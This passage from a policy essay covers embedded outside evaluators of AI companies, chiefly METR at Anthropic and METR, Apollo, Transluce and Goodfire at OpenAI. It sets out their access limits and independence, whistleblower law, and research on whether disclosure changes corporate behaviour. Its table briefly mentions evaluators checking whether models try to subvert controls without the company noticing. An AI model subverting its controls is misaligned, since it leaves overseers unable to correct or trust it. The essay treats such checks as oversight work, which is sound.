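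Amodei promised such access in September 2026, comparing it to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and Altman later did the same. In October Anthropic gave company equipment, workspace and internal tools to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI announced four partners in November.

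| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | The same, and OpenAI must confirm anything that rests only on talks with staff |
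| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators are a clear improvement on earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it can't publish all its safety information, so it lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions. It also wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

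METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI pays only for computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is more open to question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

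Money isn't the only possible tie between an evaluator and an AI company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges's better argument is that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending that access would embarrass Anthropic, but embarrassment is a much weaker restraint than law.

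OpenAI's programme also gives less than Altman promised. Transluce says its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers criticise the gap between the promise and the programme. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, which might prevent a definite finding. The public knows this because the deal lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced.

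These evaluators examine models, tests and safeguards, and none has a remit to find out who influenced a decision. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, because Amodei's pledge included checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But an evaluator could find that a test was too short without asking whether an investor wanted it shortened. Widening the remit would not be difficult. An evaluator who could read the dated drafts of a release plan, and the messages that came with each change, would have the kind of evidence the Larkfield case needed.

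The evaluators may still help with the older problem of keeping directors informed. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take complaints about its access directly to that committee. Its members will then have information that the chief executive hasn't edited. Such information might have been more useful to the directors in November 2023 than any published report.

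The federal whistleblower bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person doing the work. Transluce and METR refuse payment to protect their independence, so the bill would not protect their staff from retaliation by the company they inspect. Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement. Congress could also require outside audits, which would deal with Gyges's objection. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports a bill to do so.

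### Cost, confidentiality and evasion

The best evidence that disclosure can change companies' behavior, despite their objection that it is expensive and nobody reads it, comes from mining. A 2010 American law made listed companies include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already published them. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen and three colleagues found that safety citations at these mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13% compared with other mines. Productivity also fell slightly. The study suggests that who sees a fact matters, as well as whether it is public. An AI company's investor contracts may have more effect if its directors and shareholders see them than if they are only filed in an archive.

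Filing a few contracts would cost a company like OpenAI almost nothing, but it could be a burden for a start-up with ten employees, so any rule should probably exempt companies below a certain size.

Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Contracts contain prices, evaluators see security weaknesses, and directors may stop speaking frankly if they expect their words to be published. Evidence on the last worry comes from the US central bank. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed, and the bank began publishing them with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, also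 found more conformity, but concluded that better preparation by newer members was the larger effect.

AI boards can make influence visible without publishing their debates, by disclosing the contracts, shareholdings and outside interests that exist before a meeting starts. Regulators can also read documents in private, as the FTC did, but then the public depends on the regulator to use them well. If documents are published with redactions, readers should at least be able to tell which company held which right.

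Disclosure can even make behaviour worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. The advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, perhaps because they felt the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses became less accurate. An official who has disclosed his investments may feel similarly free to argue for them, so it is better for him to sell any that create a serious conflict than only to disclose them.

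The last objection is that pressure will move to places where nobody keeps records, and this does happen. After Congress tightened its lobbying rules in 2007, the number of registered lobbyists fell. The Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in American politics, found that 46% of the people who had reported lobbying in 2011 but not in 2012 still worked for the same employers. Some had surely changed what they did, but probably not all of them. Sutskever's disappearing email and the chat channel that some OpenAI staff reportedly avoided are smaller examples.

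Contracts are harder to hide than conversations. An investor can make a request over dinner instead of by email, but it can't easily leave a veto, an exclusive supply deal or a loan unwritten, because it may one day need a court to enforce the terms. A rule on publishing contracts would therefore miss many attempts at influence but reveal much of the leverage that makes them effective.
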